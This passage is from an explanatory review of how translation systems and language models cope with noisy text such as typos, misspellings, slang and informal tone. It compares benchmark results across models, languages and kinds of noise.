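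This version of GPT-3.5 dates from late 2023 and is no longer current. OpenAI hasn't published its design or training data, so we can't tell from its results what made it robust. But the results show that a general-purpose model could already handle badly typed text in major European languages by then.

Peters and Martins also checked how fluent the translations were by measuring how predictable the text was to a small English language model. As they added more letter swaps to French sentences, NLLB-200 and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English, even where the translations got worse. Readers are less likely to notice a mistranslation in a fluent sentence than in a garbled one.

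### Why size and multilingual training don't explain it

OPUS-MT was the only system in the comparison that covered a single language pair, and every other system was at least 14 times larger. The other systems may be more robust because of their size, or because learning many languages makes a model more tolerant of odd spellings.

To test this, Peters and Martins repeated the English–French letter swaps with three more multilingual models. Two of them were nearly the same size, a version of NLLB-200 with 1.3 billion parameters and M2M-100 with 1.2 billion. The NLLB model behaved much like the 3.3-billion-parameter version, while M2M-100 lost almost as much quality as OPUS-MT.

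The third model, an NLLB version with 600 million parameters, ranked between the two in robustness, ahead of a multilingual model twice its size. Its developers had trained it to imitate a 54-billion-parameter model, which may have helped. Size doesn't explain the main results either, since TowerInstruct has twice as many parameters as the larger NLLB model but lost more from swapped letters and wrong keys.

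Peters and Martins leave the cause open, but the training data is a plausible one. In the byte-patch experiment in the previous section, Llama 3.1 handled noisy text much better than a subword model of about the same size trained on one sixteenth as much data. More web text presumably also contains more misspelt words with enough context for a model to learn what they mean. But the two models differed in other ways too, and nobody seems to have varied only the amount of misspelt text in the training data of a large translation model.

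### From letter swaps to real posts

A system's slope should predict how much it loses on real text with a known rate of misspellings. MTNT's English comments have 2.18 misspellings per 100 words. OPUS-MT's slope for English–French letter swaps is −71.02, so its predicted loss on these comments is 0.0218 × 71.02, or about 1.5 COMET points. The predicted loss for GPT-3.5 is 0.1 points.

If misspellings were the only new difficulty in MTNT, the gap between two systems there should be the gap on clean text plus the difference between their predicted losses. This table compares each system with GPT-3.5:

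| COMET points behind GPT-3.5, English–French | OPUS-MT | NLLB-200 | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| On clean FLORES text | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Extra loss predicted from misspellings | 1.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Predicted gap on MTNT | 2.54 | 1.10 | 0.35 |
| Actual gap on MTNT | 3.82 | 2.13 | 0.68 |

The actual gaps are one and a half to two times as large as predicted. From French to English, OPUS-MT was only 0.2 points behind GPT-3.5 on clean text but 4.7 points behind on MTNT. Tolerance of typos therefore explains only part of GPT-3.5's advantage on MTNT's Reddit comments. GPT-3.5 may also know more of the slang, names and jargon.

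This calculation is rough. COMET points on encyclopaedic sentences and on Reddit comments aren't equivalent. GPT-3.5 scored 7.5 points lower on MTNT than on FLORES, but its slope accounts for only 0.1 of those points. The slopes may underestimate the damage at noise levels as low as 2%, and real misspellings may be harder to translate than swapped letters. GPT-3.5 may also have trained on MTNT.

The tweets in MultiLexNorm avoid some of these problems because they have clean versions. About 7% to 9% of their words are non-standard. The table shows how much the estimated quality fell when the systems translated the original tweets instead of the corrected ones (the ΔQE measure described earlier):

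| Direction | OPUS-MT | NLLB-200 | TowerInstruct | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 6.54 | 2.73 | 1.74 | 1.15 |
| German–English | 4.04 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 1.32 |
| English–Spanish | 4.51 | 2.16 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| Spanish–English | 2.80 | 2.39 | 1.98 | 0.91 |

The four systems rank in the same order in every direction, so robustness to synthetic noise gives some indication of how they handle real tweets, but it exaggerates the differences between them. On English–German letter swaps, OPUS-MT's slope was 19 times as steep as GPT-3.5's, while its loss on the tweets was less than 6 times as large. From German to English, the ratio was 15 on letter swaps and 3 on tweets.

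A strong model can often recover a word with swapped letters, probably because all the right letters are still there and the context helps. An abbreviation in a tweet may leave too few letters for that, in which case the model has to know the abbreviation already. A test with only swapped letters therefore makes a strong model look more robust to noise than it is.

### Reddit posts by kind of noise

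RoCS-MT gives more detailed results, because its labels make it possible to measure how well a system handles each kind of noise. Bawden and Sagot used it to test the systems at the 2023 WMT conference. GPT-4 was the most robust, scoring only 2.1 to 3.2 COMET points lower on the original sentences than on the normalised ones, depending on the target language. The two NLLB-200 systems lost about 5 points, and CUNI-DocTransformer, a Czech system that Charles University had trained on parallel data, lost 14.6.

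The Czech system scored 1.7 points below GPT-4 on normalised text (84.0 against 85.7), but 13.1 points below it on the original posts. Peters and Martins found the same pattern with synthetic errors, whereas the noise in these posts is natural.

These are the COMET scores for English–Czech sentences that contain each kind of noise. ONLINE-W is an anonymised commercial service:

| Sentences with | GPT-4 | NLLB-200 | ONLINE-W | CUNI-DocTransformer |
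|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic spelling | 79.8 | 72.1 | 66.3 | 52.1 |
| Contractions ("wud") | 81.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 55.3 |
| Missing vowels ("nvr") | 84.8 | 78.1 | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| Acronyms | 78.5 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 58.3 |
| Spelling errors | 82.4 | 76.0 | 71.7 | 58.9 |
| Grammatical errors | 81.6 | 75.0 | 70.4 | 60.9 |
| Lengthened words | 81.0 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 66.0 |
| *All sentences* | 82.5 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 69.4 |

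The rows contain different sentences, so comparing systems within a row is safer than comparing scores across rows. On sentences with phonetic spelling, the Czech system scored 17 points below its own average and GPT-4 less than 3 points below. The set includes "Dhat kwik beizh fawks jmmpd" ("That quick beige fox jumped"), in which no word has its standard spelling. GPT-4's lowest scores were for acronyms, shortened words and phonetic spelling. Readers often need to know the convention to understand these forms.

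GPT-4 also had the smallest increase in copied words when it translated the original posts instead of the clean ones. It sometimes kept the writer's style in the translation, but inconsistently, even within a sentence. COMET could have penalised keeping the style, because the references are in standard language.

GPT-4 may have seen the posts in training, and its prompt included five example translations. Bawden and Sagot had no GPT-4 results without the examples, so the effect of the examples is unknown.

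Language models have since overtaken dedicated translation services in general tests. The 2025 WMT evaluation included social media text, news, literature and speech. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, counted how often each system won in the human evaluation, and Google's Gemini 2.5 won most often. Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex did worse than the language models on every task.

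This is good evidence that language models were the better choice for social media text in 2025. It is weaker evidence that they are robust to noise, because a system can win on noisy posts by translating everything better. Human judgements also matter more than they used to. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that produce several candidate translations and pick one with a scoring model. The call for the next edition, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026), mentions informal forms such as "yuhuuu" and "tbh" and promises human evaluation of every system.

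### Typing errors in twelve languages

Small open models, by contrast, translated worse as the error rate rose in the MulTypo study from October 2025. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested 18 such models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using the keyboard-based noise described in an earlier section. The models translated 500 FLORES sentences in each direction between English and eleven other languages, with errors in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words.

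All three families of models (Gemma, Qwen and OLMo) handled typos better when translating from English than into English. The difference was clearest for languages such as Armenian and Georgian, which have their own scripts and much less training text. The result probably reflects how well a model processes the source language, since that is the language containing the typos. The models were trained on more English than any other language.

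TowerInstruct showed the same difference in Peters and Martins's tests. Its slope for swapped letters was −19.4 from English to German and −28.5 from German to English. NLLB-200, which learned from parallel data in 202 languages, was slightly more robust from German to English (−18.2) than from English to German (−22.5). So the weakness with noisy German input may come from the large share of English in the training data of general language models.

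Zhao, Liu and colleagues also report how much of their score the models lost in each language with 10% typos. These figures combine translation with question answering, mathematics and other tasks:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% gain | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | 0.2% gain | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
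| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

They conclude that English is consistently among the most robust languages. That is true of Gemma and OLMo, but typos harmed Qwen less in four other languages than in English. The mix of tasks also varied by language. Mathematics was especially sensitive to typos, and Greek had no mathematics test. Bengali had one but lacked the task on which typos did the least harm, so some of the difference between these two languages may come from the tests.

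Typos usually lowered larger models' scores less. Across all tasks, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score at the 10% typo rate and the largest lost 3.7%. The smallest and largest OLMo models lost 9.5% and 4.3%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores without making them more robust.

These results don't cover errors in numbers. The program never altered digits or number words, because a changed number would have made some tasks unsolvable. A typo in a price or a dose could do far more harm than one in an ordinary word, and a model is unlikely to detect it.

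### Noisy examples in the prompt

Language models can learn from examples in the prompt without further training. A developer can try to make translation more robust to noise by placing a few noisy source sentences, with correct translations, before the sentence to be translated. For a support service, one example might be "pls cancel my oder" with "Bitte stornieren Sie meine Bestellung". The examples are meant to get the model to write normal German despite errors in the source.

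In 2024, Pan and colleagues studied whether models can learn robustness from noisy examples. Zhao, Liu and colleagues later tried something very similar with the nine of their 18 models that were trained to follow instructions. They put typos into the example inputs at the same rate as in the test, left the answers correct, and compared prompts with zero, one, three and five examples.

Giving Gemma and Qwen up to three examples improved their scores on clean and noisy text by about the same amount, so the loss from typos hardly changed. For OLMo, more examples didn't help and sometimes made the scores worse.

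These results also combine several tasks, so examples could still make translation more robust. Examples seem more promising for abbreviations than for typos. If one pairs "tbh" with "ehrlich gesagt", the model can reuse that meaning in the next sentence, but an example with "oder" for "order" helps little with "recieve" or "tmie". A developer could choose examples with the abbreviations their users type most often, and test separately on clean and noisy messages whether they help.

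### Slang and tone

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested slang directly in *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts*. They had bilingual experts translate posts and comments from a Chinese platform into Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian, then compared 22 systems.

The longer posts measured whether slang and newly coined words survived translation. The test worked as follows:

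1. GPT-5 found the slang in each Chinese post and the matching words in the expert translation.
2. GPT-5 suggested other acceptable translations of each term.
3. People removed the bad suggestions, which left an average of 6.6 per term.
4. A program checked whether a system's output contained a close match to any accepted version.

The slang success rate is the average share of terms that passed. Of the 1,183 posts, 619 contained slang. For the short comments, a language model also rated how well each translation kept the original tone and style, on a scale of one to five stars. The table gives averages over the five target languages. Overall quality is the score of XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, on the longer posts:

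| System | Overall quality | Slang success | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.3 | 77.7% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.2 | 71.3% | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.1 | 68.5% | 3.64 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 64.9% | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.1 | 61.0% | 3.41 |
| Google Translate | 81.9 | 53.6% | 3.17 |
| Hunyuan-MT-7B | 83.7 | 51.6% | 3.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.0 | 34.9% | 2.50 |
| NLLB-200 | 65.5 | 23.5% | 2.13 |

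GPT-4o and GPT-5 score almost the same on overall quality but differ by 13 points on slang. NLLB-200 did worst on slang, although it is fairly robust to typos. This is partly because it translates poorly from Chinese in general, but a model can also handle misspellings without knowing what a slang expression means.

The results probably overstate GPT-5's lead, because GPT-5 wrote the lists of accepted translations and its own choice of words was more likely to be on them. The reviewers removed bad suggestions but don't seem to have added good ones, so any system could be marked wrong for an unusual but correct translation. The bias towards GPT-5's wording can't easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4, from another company, beat GPT-4o by 6 points.

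Warning in the prompt that the text might contain slang raised GPT-4o's success rate by 2.2 points and those of two small Qwen models by about one. The models could evidently translate some terms that they had got wrong without the warning. For the terms they still didn't translate properly, a developer would have to supply the meaning, for example in a glossary.

Asking the models to preserve tone made no notable difference. The tone results are harder to interpret because there is no score for the experts' own translations. The best models got about 3.7 stars from this judge, which leaves little room for improvement if a professional would get about the same, but much more if a professional would get 4.8.

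### Rare languages and dialects

Some languages are difficult to translate even without typos because they have relatively little parallel text. Lopo, Sari and Herwanto (2026), in *Lius*, point out that Javanese has more than 84 million speakers but only 12 million sentence pairs in the OPUS collection. Dutch has far fewer speakers but more than 400 million pairs.

Kupang Malay is a creole with about 5.3 million speakers in eastern Indonesia. One study trained small language models, with at most 1.2 billion parameters, on 53,000 Indonesian–Kupang Malay sentence pairs and on instructions built from a dictionary, which covered, for instance, which words sound alike or belong together. These models beat existing translation systems and multilingual language models by 10 to 13 points on several measures. Training with the dictionary instructions improved scores by 4 to 6 points over ordinary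 fine-tuning.

The experiment tested translation into the creole, without noisy input, so it is only indirect evidence here. The language models it compared were also open models of modest size that had not been trained on the new sentence pairs. Still, the result suggests that for such a language, a few tens of thousands of good sentence pairs can improve translation more than using a much larger general model.

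The Hausa study from the previous section is more direct evidence, because even GPT-5.1 translated better after a program had corrected the errors.

### Has scale solved the problem?

The best argument that noise is no longer a serious problem, at least for major languages, is that the remaining losses are small. If 5% of the words in a message have a wrong letter from a neighbouring key, GPT-3.5's average slope of −9.7 predicts a loss of about half a COMET point. GPT-4 lost about 3 points on English–German RoCS-MT, whose posts were chosen for their difficulty, so its average loss on ordinary messages should be much smaller. Few developers would build a special defence to prevent such small losses, and current models are probably even more robust.

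Larger models also seem to translate slang better. In the Chinese test, success rose from 35% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 61% for the largest, and from 47% to 59% between the 4-billion and 27-billion versions of Gemma 3. On this view, the next generation of models will fix the remaining failures.

The opposing argument is that one missed slang term may lead a reader to misunderstand the whole post, even if the rest is fluent and the COMET score is high, so such averages measure the wrong thing. About half of the posts contained slang, and GPT-5 failed on about 22% of the slang in those posts. That is at least one missed term for every nine posts, although some of the translations counted as misses will have been good ones that weren't on the list.

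Larger models alone may not close this gap. People keep inventing expressions, and a model can't have learned one that appeared after its training ended. It could look the term up or guess its meaning from context, but extra parameters don't supply the missing information. Languages that people seldom write down pose a similar problem, because making a model bigger doesn't give it more text to learn from.

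The disagreement is therefore partly about what "noise" includes. There is good evidence that a strong language model now handles most keyboard slips and ordinary misspellings in widely written languages. The evidence is much weaker if noise also includes slang and deliberate style. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so their successors may already do better on the same posts. Many services also run small models to save money or to keep messages on the user's device, and even plain typos remain a measurable problem for those models.
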